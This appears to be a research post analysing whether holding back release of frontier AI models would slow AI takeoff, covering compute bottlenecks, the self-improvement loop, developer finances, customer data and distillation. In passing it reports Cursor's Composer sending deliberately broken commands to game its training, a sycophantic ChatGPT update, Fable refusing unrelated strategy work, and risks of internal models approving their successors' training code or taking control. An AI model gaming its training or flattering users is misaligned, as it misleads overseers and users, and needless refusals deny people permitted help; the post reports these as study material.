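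The AI Futures Model offers a way to see how much scarce chips would slow a takeoff. Suppose a developer loses 90% of its research computing, and its supply of computing then stays fixed. If chips hardly mattered, its progress would hardly slow, and if nothing else mattered, its progress would slow tenfold. In simulations with a version of the model in which a better algorithm helps only the training done after its discovery, takeoff was about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. When a company has equally capable AI at each point of comparison, the slowdown is roughly

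*slowdown = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))*

With the toy values of λ and β, this is 5.4. The smaller research effort accounts for a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4. The rest arises because the developer must make up for missing training chips with better software, so it has used up more of the easy ideas by the time it reaches a given level of ability. By the same formula, the 29% increase in chips from a release ban would make takeoff about 20% faster. This is somewhat more than the 16% for software alone because the extra chips would also enlarge the training runs.

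These simulations partly support both sides. In the AI Futures Model, experiment chips limit research more than anything else during takeoff, as the sceptics say. But progress continues with a tenth of the chips, and with all of them it still speeds up in a sizeable share of the model's runs. These results depend on uncertain inputs. The forecasters estimated how much software progress depends on experiment chips by polling AI researchers, and the current rate of software progress is the largest source of uncertainty. The simulations also treat training as one continuous run, but a real developer sometimes has to train a new model from scratch. That would take far longer on a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be larger.

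In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026) pointed out in *Updates from METR report* that the growth of computing had not accelerated and that only the supply of labour had, thanks to AI. If computing were a strong bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference, so he considers the strong bottleneck view refuted.

A doubling doesn't show what would happen at a speedup of ten or a hundred, and Davidson has always found a later bottleneck more plausible than an immediate one. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before the METR estimate, but still far from inevitable. He also expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if it didn't keep accelerating.

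Whitfill and Cunningham had reached a similar position in July. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short commentary on the longer paper, they listed shortages of data, training chips and experiments among the things that might make an acceleration fizzle out. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

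Whitfill and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, called for experiments to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible experiment in which a developer would give its teams randomly different amounts of labour and chips, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest a cheaper version, in which the developer would ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Only the companies can run either version, and no results of this kind have been published.

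### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the core loop already exceeds 1. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. With r at about 1, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

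The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A year or so later, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own speedup at about four times, in a survey that the company reported with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. In the toy case, 9% a point makes s about 0.6, so the loop resembled the slow column of the table more than the fast one.

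Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Engineers tend to overestimate their own speedup, and labour is only one part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering produces a smaller gain in research. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But Thomas Kwa argued in a July post listed in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone had probably made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. He inferred this from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI.

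There is also a rising trend that the average doesn't show. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because chips are scarce, this growth suggests that the agents were helping.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software progress triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study of pre-training. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate, for the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. If that is right and research input still only tripled, r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research input has probably grown faster than that recently, partly because of coding agents, and that would lower r. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on r, a ratio that could be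 wrong by a factor of two.

#### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far better access than outsiders normally get. Anthropic showed METR internal data on training and computing, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

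Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer fits when the data include recent internal models, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

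Fast progress alone doesn't prove that the loop is strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented reasoning models without help from AI, and some of the recent gains may have come from developers finding an unusually productive line of research.

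Davidson replies that a sceptic must raise his estimate of some part of the loop whether or not AI caused the speedup. If AI caused it, better AI adds more to research labour than he had thought. Otherwise, the same research effort yields more progress than he had thought, which also makes a future loop stronger. The argument is sound but limited, because a single productive discovery raises the yield of research only until others have exploited it.

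#### What agents can and can't do

Tests of the agents help explain why the loop is strong enough to double the pace of progress but may still depend on people. AI is improving very quickly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and that some abilities kept improving exponentially in the new tests, which include much longer tasks.

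In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tested how much a better model helps a person. They gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial was a small pilot with a single task, and agents do best on tasks like this one, where anyone can measure the result. But because the models were randomly assigned, the result doesn't rely on engineers' guesses about their own speedup.

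Agents do worse when success is hard to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training them to choose a research direction is harder because the answer may take months to appear.

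In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a problem that people had recently solved with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that method. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, they achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI research, and warn that AI will produce claims that it can. The test compares the agents with one good human idea, so it provides little evidence about how many smaller improvements they could find.

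In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for experiments for each question. The researchers who wrote those two papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

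The agents proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, then tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The AI reviewers they were told to consult found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, though work this weak would probably have failed a blind review too.

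Anthropic's own figures on its models' judgement are more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company compared its models with its researchers on AI research decisions, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The two kinds of test may give different results because choosing the next step in a project that people have already designed is easier than carrying a project from question to paper.

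At Anthropic, agents write the code and run the experiments, while people pick the question, notice when an approach has failed and decide whether a result is real. The agents in these tests lacked those last three abilities. Work shifts the same way in Kwa's model, where staff concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do.

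## How lost sales reach the research budget

A developer that can't release its new models sells less. Investors then expect lower returns and put in less money, so the developer gets fewer chips and its researchers run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for this effect by adding two income terms to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but they didn't estimate the values of those terms. Company accounts and research on computing provide rough estimates.

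### How much of the bill customers pay

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Sales therefore covered about 48% of its roughly $20.9 billion in costs. The adjusted figure leaves out the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost $2.6 billion that quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If the shares count as a cost, sales covered about 43%. An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much new money OpenAI needed from investors.

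Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs with its own revenue. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) took the equivalent figures from the company's IPO prospectus.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted costs (without staff shares) | $20.9 billion | about $14.4 billion |
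| Share of adjusted costs that sales covered | 48% | 118% |
| The same share one quarter earlier | 40% | 123% |
| Costs with staff shares | about $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Share of those costs that sales covered | 43% | 97% |

Anthropic's adjusted costs also leave out a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Adding, say, $2 billion of these sales to both OpenAI's revenue and its costs would raise OpenAI's figure from 48% to 52%, so the accounting explains little of the difference.

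OpenAI's dependence on investors is shrinking slowly. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so sales covered 38% of costs, according to leaked accounts summarised by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, by contrast, can pay for AI research out of their revenue from advertising, online shopping, office software and cloud computing. A release ban would lower the return on that research without cutting off its funding. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described how Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. If Anthropic's sales fell, the three companies could lend it more money or keep more of the chips for themselves.

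A ban on new models would not eliminate a developer's sales, because customers could keep using the old ones. When the US government's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic kept all its other models on sale. But sales growth depends heavily on new models. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and by nearly 50% in the third, and according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, the rebound came from demand for its more recent models and its business products. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% over the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers seem to respond within a quarter or so, so if only one developer had to hold back its models, its growth would probably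 slow about that quickly.

### From a lost sale to a missing chip

The next step can take much longer, since a developer with savings can keep buying chips after its sales fall. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its third-quarter costs, excluding the donation charge, were about $15.5 billion. If it had lost every customer, the money would have lasted more than two years with costs at that level, or about a year and a half if costs had grown by 20% each quarter. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has less protection. If its revenue fell by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, its adjusted quarterly loss would rise from $10.9 billion to $12.9 billion, and investors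 would have to cover most of the difference.

Contracts further delay the effect of lost sales on the research budget. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Forlini reported that some of the contracts run for up to 20 years, and that some of the capacity will start only between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic would still be committed to this spending if sales fell in 2027.

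Anthropic could give up some of its chips much sooner. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, so the short-term commitments made up about half of the spending but, given the higher prices, less than half of the chips. A company short of money would presumably drop these chips first. If it had rented them mainly to serve customers it no longer had, its researchers might lose nothing.

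For larger additions, a 2025 analysis by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI is a useful guide. They estimated how the lead time, from planning a new AI model to deploying it, varies with investment in computing.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
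| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The same delays apply when investors pull back. If they decline to pay for a very large data centre today, the developer will have fewer chips in two or three years, but until then it will still receive the chips that earlier investors paid for. The leading developers are now at the lower end of the table, where lead times are longest. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Edelman and Ho acknowledged that political will and heavy spending could shorten other projects.

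Edelman and Ho also explained why investors might care about release in particular. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting products reach customers, and then decide about the next one. Edelman and Ho's best guess was that each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of computing had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but they expected the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

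A rule that held back every new model for six months would add to each of these waits. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years. If investors had to wait six more months to see the product earn money, it would take 3.4 years, and growth would fall to about twofold a year. A single six-month hold would delay growth by at most six months. The calculation assumes that investors insist on seeing sales, but Edelman and Ho acknowledged that better tests of AI might one day let investors judge the returns before a release.

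The developer also decides which work to cut back. Edelman and Ho thought that even if a company's total stock of chips grew more slowly, it could keep increasing the size of its largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, so the first effect of a funding problem might be slower discovery of new algorithms, which outsiders would find hard to notice.

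### From missing chips to slower progress

The remaining question is how much a smaller supply of chips slows AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. They began with two equations:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)*

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and their product, A × C, is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The lower equation is the software progress equation with A in place of S and experiment compute, E, as the only research input.

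In steady growth, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Training and experiments draw on the same research computing, and if each keeps a constant share of it, both grow as fast as the total. The result is

*growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing*

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which could happen only if γ was constant too. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

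Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with training compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. The slope gave a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They did not consider the evidence decisive, because it came from only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown in computing would cause longer delays than in their main forecast.

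When the model uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far lost sales would set a developer back. With λ/β at about 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues took from earlier work on OpenAI, the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's finances loses a fifth of its sales, nobody makes up the difference, and it cuts all its spending equally. Its research computing falls by about 10%. In the long run its time horizon is about 9% shorter than it would have been, which puts it one month behind at the seven-month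 doubling time of 2019–2025. If it lost every customer but investors kept paying their half of the costs, it would end up about six months behind. Losing the investors would stop the developer altogether, so their reaction matters more than the lost sales.

These are one-off cuts, after which computing grows as fast as before. A lasting cut in growth is more serious. If computing grows half as fast for one year and then returns to its earlier growth rate, the developer stays six months behind where it would have been. If growth stays at half speed, the developer falls another six months behind every year.

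The derivation ignores some delays. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that new chips improve algorithms and models at once, though they noted that training takes time. They also assumed that software progress settles quickly at its new rate, within months while computing is growing fast, but it may take longer. If λ is 0.6, as in the toy case above, and computing had been growing 3.3-fold a year before its growth halved, software progress would take a little over a year to get halfway down to its new rate. Slower growth in computing would affect training runs sooner.

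Their assumptions also rule out a software-only explosion, because AI researchers add nothing when experiment chips are the only research input. They acknowledged this and limited their forecasts to the period before any such explosion begins. When they added human researchers to the equation in an appendix, halving the growth of computing slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the company kept hiring as before.

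The appendix doesn't cover AI researchers, but its equation can be extended to them. Suppose AI agents do all the research labour, and their number rises with both chips and software efficiency. With the appendix's values, the core loop is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Because this is below 1, long-run progress is still proportional to the growth of computing, so a funding shock that slowed that growth would still slow progress by the same proportion. The multiplier is larger than before because each extra chip also runs more researchers.

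Progress since 2025 counts against the version without AI labour. In METR's tests, the time horizon has been doubling about every four months, faster than the seven months the forecast assumed. Davidson observed that computing growth, in METR's estimate for Anthropic, had not sped up to match. Something besides chips has probably contributed, and the most obvious candidate is AI's own work on research. The formula is still useful for estimating how much a given loss of chips would slow progress, but forecasters should not treat a slowdown in computing as a ceiling on progress.

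### What investors are paying for

People have disagreed for years about whether holding back releases would slow the development of the most capable AI systems by reducing funding. In a 2022 exchange on an online forum, one participant said it would, and challenged those who disagreed to say whether they doubted that funding would fall or that less funding would slow progress.

The reply was that the best models then had little to do with funding. Chips had become cheaper mostly because of video games, general progress in semiconductors and the sale of weaker AI systems. Google valued DeepMind, its AI laboratory, for narrow products such as speech synthesis and as a long-term investment. The person who replied conceded that this might be changing, and it has. Revenue from customers now covers about half of OpenAI's costs and nearly all of Anthropic's, largely because of new models. The reply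 still applies to a laboratory inside a rich company.

Some Epoch AI authors add that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. If so, a developer that could use its models only for its own research would give up most of what its investors hope to earn. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, argues that lost revenue does slow progress, but only indirectly, because it slows the cycle of revenue, investment and research without controlling capability itself. The post adds that chipmakers get better by making more chips, so weaker demand over several years would also slow hardware progress.

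The opposing view is that investors are buying a share of what AI will earn later, so a delay matters only if it changes those earnings. OpenAI's accounts fit this view. Its adjusted loss was larger than its revenue, yet according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), it was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, made recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warned that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors who buy shares on that basis are partly paying for the research loop, which a release ban would not stop. But the loop must eventually produce something the company can sell, so a permanent ban would still matter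 under this view.

The government's restrictions of June 2026, which took Anthropic's newest models off the market for a few weeks and made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages, were a small test. The first reactions were gloomy. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" and expected pressure on valuations. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing revenue. He also predicted that Anthropic and the government would settle quickly, then clash again within weeks.

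Five months later, Anthropic completed its record share sale and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. Any damage the restrictions did to investors' confidence didn't stop either company from raising very large sums. This fits the view that a short delay changes little, but it can't show what a long one would do, because the government lifted the restrictions within weeks. Sales were also growing so fast that any small loss would be hard to see. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. Investors bought the shares anyway, presumably because they expected any repeat to be short too.

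### When a modeller should change the chip figures

A modeller who treats computing as exogenous has to decide whether a release restriction justifies assuming less of it. That depends on whether the restriction lasts longer than the investment lag and whether investors expect it to last.

A single three-month hold passes neither test. The developer has savings and contracts, and the data centres that will open during the hold are already funded, so the modeller can leave the figures unchanged. A one-year ban with a credible end date might lead a company to drop its short-term rentals and postpone some orders. Research computing would then fall only if the company chose to protect other uses instead, and under the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, losing 20% of research computing would cause a delay of about two months.

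Under an open-ended ban, investors would expect to earn less as soon as they believed the ban would last. Share prices could fall within days and fundraising within months. The supply of new chips would shrink after one to three years, and computing power would then grow more slowly for as long as the ban lasted. A modeller should lower the growth rate of computing power from that point, not just its level. If the government announced the ban two years in advance, investment could start to fall before the ban took effect.

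The length of takeoff matters as much as the length of the ban. If takeoff lasts a year, most of the data centres that investors refuse to fund at the start would have opened only after it ended, so the developer would rely on chips it already had or had on order. If takeoff lasts five years or more, nearly every step between lost sales and reduced research has time to take effect, including slower progress in chip manufacturing. Developers that depend on outside investors would be affected first, and Google could probably hold out the longest.

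## What else changes when release is held back and research continues

Customers supply data as well as money, because a developer can train its next model on how people used the last one. Rivals also use released models to copy some of their abilities and to do their own research. Release also lets governments, safety researchers and the public see what the newest AI can do. None of the four takeoff models has a variable for any of these effects, so their size has to be estimated in other ways.

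### Customer data

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses customers' sessions to train its own coding model, Composer. Cursor gives customers the current version, collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from their sessions, and converts their reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning. Engineers test the retrained version and, if it hasn't got worse, release it to customers. The cycle takes about five hours. In trials on live customers, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

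Developers mostly train coding models in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues still want real customers, because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person directing it. This kind of training also works best on attempts by the version of the model being trained, so Cursor had to give users each new version of Tab, its autocomplete model, to see how it behaved. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If a release ban left old models on sale, the developer would still collect logs, but only of the old models' behaviour.

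The largest developers can train on only part of what their customers write. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic trains on consumer users' chats and coding sessions if they allow it, and keeps that data for five years. The policy excludes business, government and education plans, and other companies' software that runs on Claude, so those customers bring in revenue but no training data. In Dean and Larsen's example, too, only a small part of customer traffic is used for training.

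A developer can also get usage data through another company's product. SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged with SpaceX, worked with Cursor to train Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from real programmers, according to *Model Drop* (2026).

User data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a ChatGPT update, and later wrote that this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Cursor's Composer model learned to send deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was leaving attempts with broken commands out of the training data.

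As a rough estimate from the software progress equation, losing this data would slow software progress by about 3% if it accounts for 5% of research input, R, and λ is 0.6. The data would have to account for more than a fifth of R before losing it outweighed the gain from moving customers' chips to research. Cursor's improvements are a few percent on measures of how well the model satisfies programmers, which is fairly different from running good experiments, so customer data probably matters less than the chips. This is a guess, since Cursor repeats the cycle many times and small gains can add up.

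### What rivals gain from a release

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists four uses for the answers: as new training text, as worked examples of reasoning, as a filter for removing errors from other data, and as grades for the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer needs only to be able to use the stronger model, not to steal its files, and release makes that access much easier.

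Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, counts more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's disclosures of February and June 2026. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If rivals react that quickly, holding a model back for three months delays their copying by about three months.

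Experts disagree about how much the copying helps. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development and said it made that development significantly faster, but gave no figure. They also said that Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

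Fable 5 went on sale in June and the agencies published their warning in September, so if the agencies are right, the data reached a rival's finished model within four months. SCSP gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, which would put Kimi K3 only about one doubling behind.

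Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he examined Anthropic's February figures and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million between them, which he estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he doubted that anyone could convert the benefit into a number of months. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn mostly from its own attempts rather than another model's. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, similarly treats copied answers as a starting point and attributes the largest gains to the reinforcement learning that follows.

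A model's starting point may still matter a good deal. CNAS points out that a model with a better start solves more of its practice problems, and so learns from harder ones. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American models doesn't settle the question, because Chinese developers may have put more effort into the skills where their models come close to American ones.

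Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on a rival's outputs mainly as a way to catch up rather than overtake. If that is right, a release restriction would do more to lengthen the leader's lead than to slow progress in the best AI.

Rivals can also use a released model as a research tool. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax wrote some of its own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Holding back release would take such tools away from followers, while the leader's staff could still use them.

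The leading company also has its own reason to hold models back. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, that a company close to automating its own researchers may gain more by using a model privately than by selling it, especially if selling would help competitors. They expect companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use. They had little public evidence when they wrote. Their examples were GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before customers did, and Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

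A release ban would therefore hurt the leader less than the lost sales alone would. It might suit the leader well if it also applied to the followers.

### How far behind outsiders would be

*Model access for third-parties*, a summer 2026 forum post, guesses that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It then uses the AI Futures Model's figures for how much AI speeds up software research to estimate how much speedup outsiders would lose. A reader can compare the speedup at one date with the speedup three or six months earlier, treating the earlier figure as what outsiders have.

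| Date | Speedup from the best internal model | Speedup from a model 3 months older | Speedup from a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 (Automated Coder) | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 (AI that outdoes top human experts) | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 (superintelligence) | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In these figures the speedup doubles at shorter and shorter intervals, so the same lag puts outsiders at a growing disadvantage. Insiders' advantage from a three-month lead grows from 1.4 times to 9 and then to 20. With a six-month lead it grows from about 1.9 times to 25 and then to almost 190. If takeoff follows the model's projection, a law that added three months to an existing three-month lag would matter little in 2028 and a great deal the following spring.

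The post concedes that the table overstates the problem, because much of what outsiders do speeds up less than software research. It also gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. That hasn't happened so far, since Fable 5.2 went on general sale after Fable 5.

For now, outsiders may be closer to AI companies in what they know about AI than in how they can use it. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck estimated that working inside an AI company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He works on AI safety at Redwood Research and often talks to company staff, so most people would learn more from a job there than he would. He thinks competition has made companies release their models quickly, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. He expects this to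 reverse if one company's AI speeds up that company's research enough to put it safely ahead, because it could then delay its releases.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the dangers of models used inside companies as invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that rules written for release may fail to address these dangers. Some of them come from using AI models to develop their successors. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies will let internal models write and approve the code that trains the next models, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. Theft is another danger, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that a model can be stolen as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is using it.

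Outsiders can still lack full access to a model after its release. According to a reply in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the safeguards on AI research, which evaluators need to remove to measure research ability. By contrast, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such limits. A researcher at Forethought wrote that Fable often refused to help with strategy work that had nothing to do with hacking.

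### Lifland's case against delaying release alone

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, thinks these drawbacks are large enough to change what safety advocates should ask for. In *Beware delaying public deployment* he recommends against delaying a model's release unless the developer also slows the model's development and internal use. He mainly worries that AI systems could take control, either to pursue their own goals or on behalf of a few people.

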